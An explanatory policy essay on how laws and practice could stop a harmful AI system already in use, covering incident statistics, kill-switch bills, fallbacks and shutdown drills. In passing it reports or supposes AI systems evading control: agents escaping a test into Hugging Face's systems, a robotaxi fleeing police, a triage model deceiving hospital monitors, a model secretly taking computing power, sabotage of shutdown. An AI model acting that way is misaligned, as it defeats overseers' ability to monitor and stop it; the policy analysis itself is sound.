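The most systematic evidence on why harmful AI keeps running comes from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms that held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

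| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| The technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or require their use | 506 | 42% |
| The technical means did not exist | 126 | 10% |

People lacked formal leverage in the 632 incidents of the last two groups, and in 80% of those what they lacked was legal. A law requiring developers to build shutdown switches would have helped most directly with the other 126. In the 340 incidents of the second group, people had formal leverage but did not use it.

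The study does not record why people left the 340 levers alone, so the figure is not a count of levers that were too costly to pull. Some people may not have noticed the harm, or may not have cared. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026, in which a man fell on an escalator, his shirt tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may press at almost no cost.

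The pattern is different for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, such as self-driving cars. In 30 of the 35 cases where such a system had no stop available, the gap was technical, which supports requiring switches. But Perez's figures also imply that in 47 of the 82 incidents where such a system kept running (57%), people had a stop available and did not use it, compared with 26% for the least autonomous tools. These numbers are small, and the models' judgements of autonomy were among their least reliable. Vehicles and robots also account for most of the 30 technical gaps, so the figures may not apply well to AI agents that work through software.

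The study has other weaknesses. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself. When he re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because he judged that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy. He acknowledges that a reader who thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of screening such content would move many cases into the technical group.

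The 80% also does not measure how often AI shutdowns fail, because the database collects things that went wrong and would rarely include a stop that prevented harm. Perez counts only stops that interrupted the harm. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Deepfakes, defamation and misinformation dominate the record, and he found only two systems that resisted being stopped, one of them a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

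His most useful finding for lawmakers may be why 241 of the systems stopped. Companies withdrew 76 of them, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 stopped because of a technical cut-off inside the system. Since a person or institution decided on most of the stops, a law's rules about who may decide, and when, probably matter more than its rules about the switch.

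### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, was the first American bill to require a full shutdown capability. Legislators passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and over $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the training run and stopping the model and all its derivatives that the developer controlled.

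The shutdown duty covered only copies "controlled" by the developer, so a developer that had published its model's weights could have met it by stopping its own copies while everyone else's kept running. This limit was realistic, since no developer can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Another clause covered some of those other copies by requiring companies that ran large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. Neither clause would have covered a hospital running a published triage model on its own servers.

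The developer itself would have decided when to shut down. It would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in a written safety protocol and follow that protocol. Strict conditions would have bound it, but it could have written vague ones, and it could have changed them later by a procedure of its own design. An outside auditor would have checked compliance each year, but no one would have had to rehearse a shutdown.

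State officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, but the attorney general could have asked a court for one. The bill prohibited developers from offering a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A judge could therefore have stopped a model before it hurt anyone, but would have had to settle the kind of dispute that defeated the triage regulator, with the company's experts arguing that the model was safe.

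SB 1047 also addressed the collateral harm of a shutdown, which few other proposals do. It would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This could have led a developer to warn hospitals first or stop its model in stages, but it could also have given one that did not want to lose customers a lawful reason to hesitate. The bill did not require hospitals or anyone else to keep a fallback, so the potential disruption could have grown every year.

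### What California enacted instead

In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53. Perez reports that it requires frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes a similar duty.

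Neither law lets anyone interrupt a model. Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the statute does not specify what the office should do with them. The law therefore helps people learn of a danger but not stop it. If the triage company reported that its model was deceiving supervisors in hospitals, the office would know more than the regulator ever did, but SB 53 would not let it order the company to do anything.

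### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would both require a shutdown capability and give a public official the authority to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down.

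The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The bill defines four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
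- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
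| **Who could order a stop** | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sued | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| **On what evidence** | Conditions the developer had written down; in court, a breach of the act | A covered incident that had already occurred outside testing |
| **How fast** | "Promptly" | "As soon as practicable" |
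| **Which copies** | Those the developer controlled, and some on large computing clusters | Those run by companies above the revenue threshold |
| **Fallback** | None required | Officials must consider it when writing the rules |
| **Rehearsal** | None required, but yearly outside audits | None required, but officials may investigate |
| **Appeal** | Through the courts | To the Secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days |

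The Secretary can act only after an incident, but just one of the four kinds involves any harm. If the triage model gave false accounts of its actions to a hospital's monitoring system, the Secretary could act before any patient suffered. But the regulator's evidence came from outside testers, and the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so the Secretary would have to wait for the same behaviour to appear in hospitals, where stopping the model does the most damage.

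Excluding tests makes sense because developers try to provoke bad behaviour so that they can fix it, and they would do less of this if every success could lead to a shutdown order. A rule that allowed milder measures after a bad test result would preserve most of that incentive. The bill partly does this by requiring officials who write the rules to consider graduated measures where there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. However, that clause concerns what companies must be able to do, and emergency orders still require an incident.

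The revenue threshold could cause a similar delay. Read literally, it applies to each system separately, so the emergency power would not cover a new model until the January after it had earned $500 million. By then many customers could depend on it. The Secretary, who would have to update the definitions every year, could close this gap by counting a company's whole family of models together.

Lieu and Moran say that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This is doubtful for both incidents. The attack on Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's own tests (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026) and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could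 argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's computers, but an unreleased model earns no revenue. Fable 5 was only three days old, and a way around its safeguards is not clearly a covered incident.

#### How quickly an order would work

An emergency order would take effect without court approval, and a company's petition to the Secretary would not suspend it. The petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company under an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affected them as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then have to verify this, because the company might miss copies of the model in its internal experiments.

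The main delay could come before the order, because a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's agents took about two days to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Nobody would have to test the switch in advance, so an emergency could be the first time anyone tried all four abilities on a system with millions of users.

The bill does little to address the harm a shutdown would cause to others. In writing the rules, officials would have to consider whether a company should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but they could then require nothing. An emergency order only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary would have no legal duty to weigh the patients who would go unsorted. Any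 real Secretary would still think about them and might decide not to act. The Secretary would not have to use the power, and nobody else could issue the order.

#### Where the bills stand

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it does not, supporters will have to reintroduce it in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. They also say it is unclear what Congress will do about AI and that states may move faster.

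The rival FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Secretary could therefore act before an incident. But the power applies to development, and stopping development does little collateral damage and is already fairly easy. As described, neither bill clearly covers the hardest case, a model in wide use that is probably dangerous but has not yet misbehaved outside a test.

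The FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep any state law that was more protective, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed.

### Stop powers outside the United States

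Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies that govern AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to AI systems that are already running.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers halt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but no public authority can press that button. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, an organisation that uses such a system will have to suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as the provider instructs poses a risk. In the triage case, this duty would fall on the hospitals, which would suffer most from the stop. They cannot inspect the model, so they would depend on the provider for most of what they knew about its risks.

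Public authorities in the EU can order companies to withdraw or recall a high-risk system, and the legal definition of a recall includes disabling the system. This is slower than an emergency order, because a company whose system breaks the rules can have up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

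European officials may also struggle to establish that an incident is serious enough to report. The law's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote it for complete AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that only the category of harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

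South Korea's law has a better trigger because officials need not wait for an incident. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. But the government can only recommend that developers build the shutdown function, so officials have authority over a switch that may not exist. SB 1047 would have required the switch but given no official direct authority over it. Perez also doubts that South Korea's power would work in an emergency, because dozens of agencies could use it and none is responsible for preparing to use it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, gives companies and officials clearer roles, but officials' main power to suspend a system applies only after a serious incident.

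Developers' policies do not fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each committed to delaying or halting development or deployment in some circumstances, but Perez finds that none of their frameworks provides for stopping a model that is already running. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not address stopping a model.

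#### One order may not stop an agent

Even a well-drafted shutdown order could leave an AI agent partly running. Perez distinguishes six places where people could interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to other tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. Suppose an agent built on the triage model also orders supplies for the hospitals. If its developer stops the model, supplies the agent has already ordered will still arrive. If a hospital cuts the agent's access to one supplier, the agent may use another. If the electricity company cuts the power, it may destroy records that investigators need.

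No law in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. The AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures but does not specify the order in which to take them. An official who took only one measure might cause most of the collateral damage and get only part of the protection, and the threshold for acting is highest in that case.

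### Could a shutdown power do more harm than good?

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. Others worry that officials would abuse it, that attackers would seize it, or that it would not reach the most dangerous models.

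#### Misuse by officials

The fear of abuse is reasonable, since a federal judge has found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official who wanted to punish a company would not need to wait for a disaster, because an agent that pursued any goal its developer did not intend could count as a loss of control. Agents misunderstand their instructions often enough that officials could probably find an example at any large developer. Information the company submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might struggle to check the evidence. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but that court has deferred once to the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic.

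As safeguards, the bill would require the Secretary to consult two other senior officials, keep the order proportionate and report the reasons to Congress. Supporters can also argue that the alternative is worse, because in June 2026 the government stopped Fable 5 without such a law, using an export-control order that it has not published. It disclosed no specific security finding, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of export law. Anthropic objected to the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

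The June order also weakens the case that a new law is necessary, since officials willing to act did so without one. A law with clear limits might make such orders fairer without making them more likely, and could make them rarer if it required better evidence. It would probably make the most difference for cautious officials who won't act without clear authority, like the FAA staff who did not know whether to ask for fighter jets on 11 September.

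Perez proposes that emergency orders should give reasons, name the specific activity to stop, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are needed. This would make it harder to use an order as a permanent punishment. But each expiry would let hospitals and payment firms press again for the service to return, perhaps before anyone had finished investigating the model.

#### Attacks on the switch

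A switch that can stop a model serving thousands of organisations would attract attackers, because anyone who controlled it could disrupt hospitals across a country without breaking into any of them. Perez therefore argues that whoever receives a stop command must be able to verify the sender's identity and authority. The AI should have no part in deciding whether a command is valid, and no way to disable the switch.

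The AI Kill Switch Act does not require such checks, though the department could add them when it writes its rules and voluntary standards. The extra danger may be modest, because an official would send the company an order and the company's own engineers would carry it out, using controls that most developers already have. An attacker would have to deceive those engineers or break into the company, and could try either today. The bill does not give the government a direct connection to every developer's servers, which would be faster but much more dangerous if someone stole access to it.

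#### Models that anyone can copy

Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act could do much about a model whose weights are public. Under the federal bill, a company that gave its model away and earned little from it would fall below the revenue threshold. Officials would, however, have to consider how developers release weights when updating the definitions. The sponsors' press release does not discuss the problem.

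Open models could make a shutdown less harmful, since hospitals that lost a commercial triage model could switch to a free one. But if both models had the same fault, a shutdown order would move patients to a model that officials could not stop.

#### Harm from acting too fast

Stopping a machine abruptly can be dangerous. An escalator that halts without warning can throw riders off balance, and Perez notes that an abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the leak that operators are trying to prevent. Safety law therefore requires such plants to have an orderly shutdown procedure. AI laws are much vaguer. The EU requires a system to halt in "a safe state" but does not define that state, which could be hard to do for an agent that is halfway through paying a hospital's suppliers.

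The sponsors answer that officials could match their response to the incident, starting with a slowdown. This is sensible, because a small step would be easier to take. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go faster. He expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to sell them into higher-stakes markets. He may be right, but if a reliable switch persuades more hospitals and banks to adopt AI, using the switch will cause more collateral harm.

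The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is strong evidence that voters want the capability to exist, but much weaker evidence that they would support an official who used it, because only a shutdown would take the service away from them.

### Making permission expire

All these laws leave a system running until somebody orders it to stop, so indecision keeps it running. Some researchers have proposed reversing this default with AI processors that would work only while the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing a digital licence. If the regulator in the triage case could not decide whether to renew the licence, the model would stop.

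Perez sees this as a partial answer to a problem common in existing laws, which often leave the company to judge whether its own system has become dangerous. Much would depend on who decided on renewals and what evidence they saw. A regulator that knew hospitals would be in trouble the morning after a licence lapsed would be under great pressure to renew it, just as it would be under pressure not to order a shutdown. Renewal could become a formality. Still, an official would have to approve each renewal, and could no longer keep a doubtful model running by asking for another month of tests.

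## What could keep a shutdown affordable?

Giving the regulator in the triage case the legal power to stop the model doesn't provide the nurses to replace it. For a shutdown to be worthwhile on the disputed evidence that regulators usually have, somebody has to reduce the harm it would do, find a way to stop only part of the system, or change what the decision-makers stand to lose. Researchers have proposed ways of doing each, and banks already have to follow some similar rules, but there is little evidence yet of how well any of them would work for AI.

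### Keeping a fallback

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that developers agree on fallbacks in advance with customers whose services are critical to people's safety. If the developer withdrew its model, these customers could return to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted contracts to require these plans and to state that the developer might withdraw a model for safety reasons.

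In the earlier example of a threatened loss of 100, suppose fallbacks cut the collateral cost of stopping the triage model from 20 to 3. The evidence the regulator needs would then fall from about 25:1 to about 3:1, which one mediocre test could come close to providing.

However, a fallback helps only if it can actually take over. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on financial firms, argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human staff count as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they do it often enough to stay competent. In one of Shelby's invented examples, a bank's chatbot answers customers, with a staffed contact centre as the fallback. If the bank keeps trimming the contact centre to save money, it will eventually have no fallback, even though its written plan hasn't changed. In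 another, a bank replaces its rule-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and scraps the old program, which it could have gone back to.

An earlier model is probably the cheapest fallback, but it may have the same fault. In the Fable 5 case, much weaker models did. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer discovers that its model has been secretly taking computing power, and refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked whether they do the same. Users may also struggle with an equally capable replacement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines the protests over GPT-4o, notes that the ways of working people build around one model may not carry over to another.

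Occasional practice may not be enough to keep human staff ready. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI were still doing some examinations without it. If AI did cause their decline, hospitals would have to give staff more unaided practice than these doctors had, and the patients examined in that practice would go without AI's help.

#### Who would pay

Suppose a fallback for the triage model costs 0.5 a year, and each year there is a 10% chance of a warning that puts the danger at 10%. Without the fallback, the threshold is 20%, so the regulator leaves the model running and society faces an expected loss of 10. With the fallback, the threshold is 3%, so the regulator stops the model at a cost of 3. The fallback therefore saves 7 per warning, or 0.7 a year on average, which is more than it costs.

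The hospitals themselves have less reason to pay for a fallback. Without one, this warning would not have led to a shutdown. Paying for one makes their own service easier to stop, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A bank in the same position would also lose business to rivals that saved the money. Few firms are therefore likely to keep adequate fallbacks voluntarily.

Perez instead proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running while an AI system is stopped, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Each industry would have its own minimum. A minimum service is cheaper than a full replacement, and firms that compete within one country would all bear the cost. Perez finds that existing American continuity rules for hospitals, banks and the power grid do not require firms to be able to work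 without AI. He also wants the supervising authority to be able to work without any system it might order stopped, since a regulator that relied on a model to analyse incident reports might hesitate to stop it.

### Spreading use, and keeping AI out of some work

Customers can also limit the disruption from losing one model by having another ready. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises firms to look for alternative models and avoid depending on a single provider. Shelby suggests building software so that the model behind it can be swapped without rewriting the rest. Maintaining a backup costs money because the firm has to keep testing a second model it may never need.

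A second model helps less if it might have the same fault as the first. Suppose that moving the hospitals to a rival model costs 3, that doing without both models costs 20, and that there is an even chance that any fault in the first is also in the rival. Stopping only the first model then halves the danger. If the loss is 100, this is worthwhile when the danger is more than 6% likely. Stopping both models removes the other half for an extra 17, which is worthwhile only when the danger is more than 34% likely. A second model therefore makes it much easier to act on moderate evidence, but above 34% the regulator still has to bear the full 20.

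No hospital can work this out alone, because it can't see how many other hospitals use the same model or whether the alternatives share a fault. Shelby points out that financial supervisors have a wider view. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators can then supervise it directly. With a similar power in health care, officials would at least see where dependence was concentrated.

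Some people want the alternatives to be domestic. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud provider, argues that Britain should rely less on foreign technology firms because, he says, they give foreign powers a kill switch over its infrastructure. Boost would benefit from that change, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that an American order can remove a model from customers everywhere. Domestic suppliers would help Britain less if many models shared the same fault. The same article reports that Lord Tim Clement-Jones has proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres in Britain, which could also stop domestic models.

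Some services may have no adequate fallback. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, suggest limiting what AI does there. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), they propose that officials first assess whether a use is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure or the military, and how a failure could spread to other systems. The AI would then get only the tools and permissions it needs for its task. The triage model might be allowed to read patients' notes and suggest a score, but not to redirect ambulances. O'Brien and colleagues also think that limiting AI's role may be safer than relying on fallbacks in some areas, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

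When people limit their use of AI, they give up some of its benefits, which in a hospital could mean lives lost every week to guard against a shutdown that might never happen. Limits are therefore easiest to justify where AI adds little or where a sudden stop would be catastrophic.

### Exit plans for banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the closest working precedent. It governs how banks and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers. Shelby notes that it covers AI systems that support a financial service.

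Under DORA, a bank needs an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function, in case the supplier fails or its service deteriorates. According to the *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* from Orbiq, a vendor of compliance templates, the bank has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data securely, and be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It also has to test the plan and review it periodically. Orbiq also says a supplementary regulation requires the plan to be realistic and based on plausible scenarios, and the tests to allow for unforeseen and persistent interruptions.

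British guidance from 2021 covers exits under stress as well as orderly ones. According to Unified Compliance, which catalogues regulations, it calls for estimates of the cost, operational impact and time needed to replace a supplier or bring the service back in-house. These are almost exactly the figures the triage regulator lacked. If every hospital had to file them, the regulator could estimate the collateral harm of a shutdown before an emergency. The estimate would probably be too low, because each hospital would assume that it could hire nurses or find another supplier while the others carried on as normal.

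Supervisors' statements suggest that banks still need to improve how they manage technology outsourcing. An IMF assessment lists outsourcing as one of three categories of technology risk that were getting worse at euro area banks in 2024, although overall technology risk was fairly stable. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest of these banks, plans to follow up on material shortcomings in how they outsource technology, according to IBM, itself a major supplier. The ECB also plans to inspect how they manage outside suppliers.

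Banks can also test their exit plans in the wrong way. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* warns that restoring a service within the same provider's systems reveals very little about a forced move to another provider, when the bank may have limited access to its old system and the new one does not yet exist. None of these sources describes a bank that has left a major provider in a hurry, so DORA is better evidence that governments can require exit plans than that the plans work. A plan to change supplier would also be useless if officials had stopped every supplier's frontier models.

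### Stopping only part of a system

O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called their proposed responses "deployment corrections". Developers can combine these or tighten them step by step. The triage examples below are invented.

| Type of correction | How a developer might use it on the triage model |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Keep access only for hospitals that have no fallback |
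| Limit how often people use it | Cap the number of patients it scores per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Stop it from acting on its scores without a nurse |
| Restrict uses | Bar it from emergency departments |
| Shut it down | Withdraw it from every hospital |

The exemptions in the first row could prevent most of the collateral harm, because a small number of customers may suffer most of it. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, criminals misuse a model, and its developer limits how often customers can use it but exempts safety-critical ones such as emergency services. In another, the developer decides against exemptions because attackers could break into the exempt customers' accounts. For a misaligned model, restricting its capabilities would make more sense than granting exemptions, which would leave it running where it could do the most harm.

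Anthropic has already restricted a model's capabilities on a large scale. Perez describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Users lost the stronger model only for those requests. After the government's order, adding one more filter was enough to bring Fable 5 back.

Planning has advanced unevenly since 2023, and the leading developers' safety frameworks still do not cover stopping a running model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) covers the same range of corrections, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to make several of them. Microsoft already asks its teams, in an internal standard from 2022, to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off a feature, and how long each change would take to reach every user. China's 2026 rules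 for humanlike chatbots require providers to have an emergency response plan and notify users before ending a service.

Perez wants a binding plan in place before an agent is deployed, covering every company whose help would be needed to stop it. He mentions the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but their cooperation was voluntary. One participant recalled that nobody could be forced to do anything because they would quit. Perez also proposes delaying some actions so that people can intervene, for example by holding an agent's bank transfers before they settle or keeping its deletions recoverable. These measures would reduce the damage done while officials decided what to do, but would also slow service.

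### Making the decision easier

Officials can make delay harder by agreeing in advance what evidence would lead to which step. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low bar for mild measures, such as filtering a model's answers, and a high one for a shutdown. Such a rule can leave the final decision to a person, unlike an automatic trigger. Perez adds a deadline. If a hospital reported credible evidence that a condition for stopping might have been met, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a decision with reasons within a fixed period. The triage regulator could still have decided to leave the model running, but it would have had to defend that decision instead of asking for another month.

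A second question is who should have the power to stop an AI system. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord that halts production, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Amazon gives customer service staff a similar power to withdraw a defective product. Giving many people this power suits stops that do little harm and are easy to reverse. A developer could sensibly let any engineer pause a training run, but probably not a model that thousands of hospitals use.

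Vaccine trials are a better model for expensive decisions. If a participant falls ill, the researchers tell the company, which has to tell the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart it, and regulators review the recommendation. In 2020 AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid-19 vaccine trials. Pausing a trial is therefore much easier than resuming one, although hardly anyone depends on a vaccine still in trials.

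An equivalent board for AI would need funding and appointments that neither developers nor their customers controlled. It should still consider the patients a shutdown would hurt, because its threshold for ordering one would match society's only if it gave a given amount of harm the same weight whether it came from the shutdown or the catastrophe.

Compensation can also bring an official's threshold closer to society's. If compensated customers complained half as much, so that the official in the earlier example felt only 10 of the shutdown's 20 units of harm, the threshold would fall from 80% to 40%. Compensation would reduce the harm to society only where it paid for replacements such as agency nurses, and it could not make up for patients' deaths.

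O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool the risk of having to withdraw a model, as shipowners pool their own risks through mutual insurance clubs. By the earlier rough estimate, a week without frontier models would cost the United States between $1 billion and $70 billion. If the chance of such a week were 1% a year, insuring everyone against it would cost an average of $10 million to $700 million a year. The pool would also need immediate access to as much as $70 billion, which probably only a government could guarantee. Hospitals that expected full compensation would have less reason to keep a fallback, so an insurer might pay only those that had recently tested one.

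### Rehearsing a shutdown

Governments usually prepare most for the risks they consider most probable and harmful. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fails for AI because experts' forecasts differ so widely. It proposes rating what a government can do in a wide range of scenarios, and tries the method on four severe threats as a proof of concept. Officials could use the method to check whether hospitals could cope without a model before agreeing on how dangerous it is.

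Ratings can be wrong, so people also need to practise. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had corrupted their core systems' databases, and had 28 of them carry out a recovery. The banks generally had plans, but the ECB told them to improve in several areas, including meeting their own recovery targets, assessing their dependence on outside technology suppliers, and estimating their losses. A regulator would also need to understand supplier dependence and likely losses before stopping a widely used model. DORA has since required certain banks to undergo a different kind of test, a simulated attack, every three years. About 80 banking groups have been told to carry one out, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

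A drill can reveal a weakness that nobody then fixes. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic in the UK. The conclusion was that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and that social care in particular would struggle. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully carried out only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

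Rehearsals for stopping AI seem to be rare. ITPro reports a Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, and the respondents may not be typical. The survey also covers only whether firms can stop an agent, and showing that they could work without one would be harder still.

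A useful drill would turn off the triage model across a whole region, since a single hospital could send its patients to neighbours that still had it. Organisers could start with a quiet weekend and let doctors turn the model back on if patients were in danger. Some patients might still wait longer than they should, and the hospitals would have to accept that small harm to learn how much harm a real shutdown would do.

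### When stopping becomes too easy

If fallbacks reduced the collateral cost to 3, the regulator would be right to stop a model that was 97% likely to be safe. Most shutdowns would then look like mistakes afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who see many false alarms start to ignore them, and users tired of interruptions could move to models that anyone can copy and no official can stop. It would also be easier for an official to use a shutdown to punish a company if hardly anyone else suffered.

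The cost of 3 might also be an underestimate. A contact centre that can cover for a chatbot for a week may not manage for a year, and a hospital's reserve of trained nurses would tire. A regulator that relied on that figure could start a shutdown too readily and then be unable to sustain it. Time limits on each stop would reduce this risk, as would starting with the mildest measure that could work. An occasional unnecessary stop would at least let the hospitals practise using their fallbacks.
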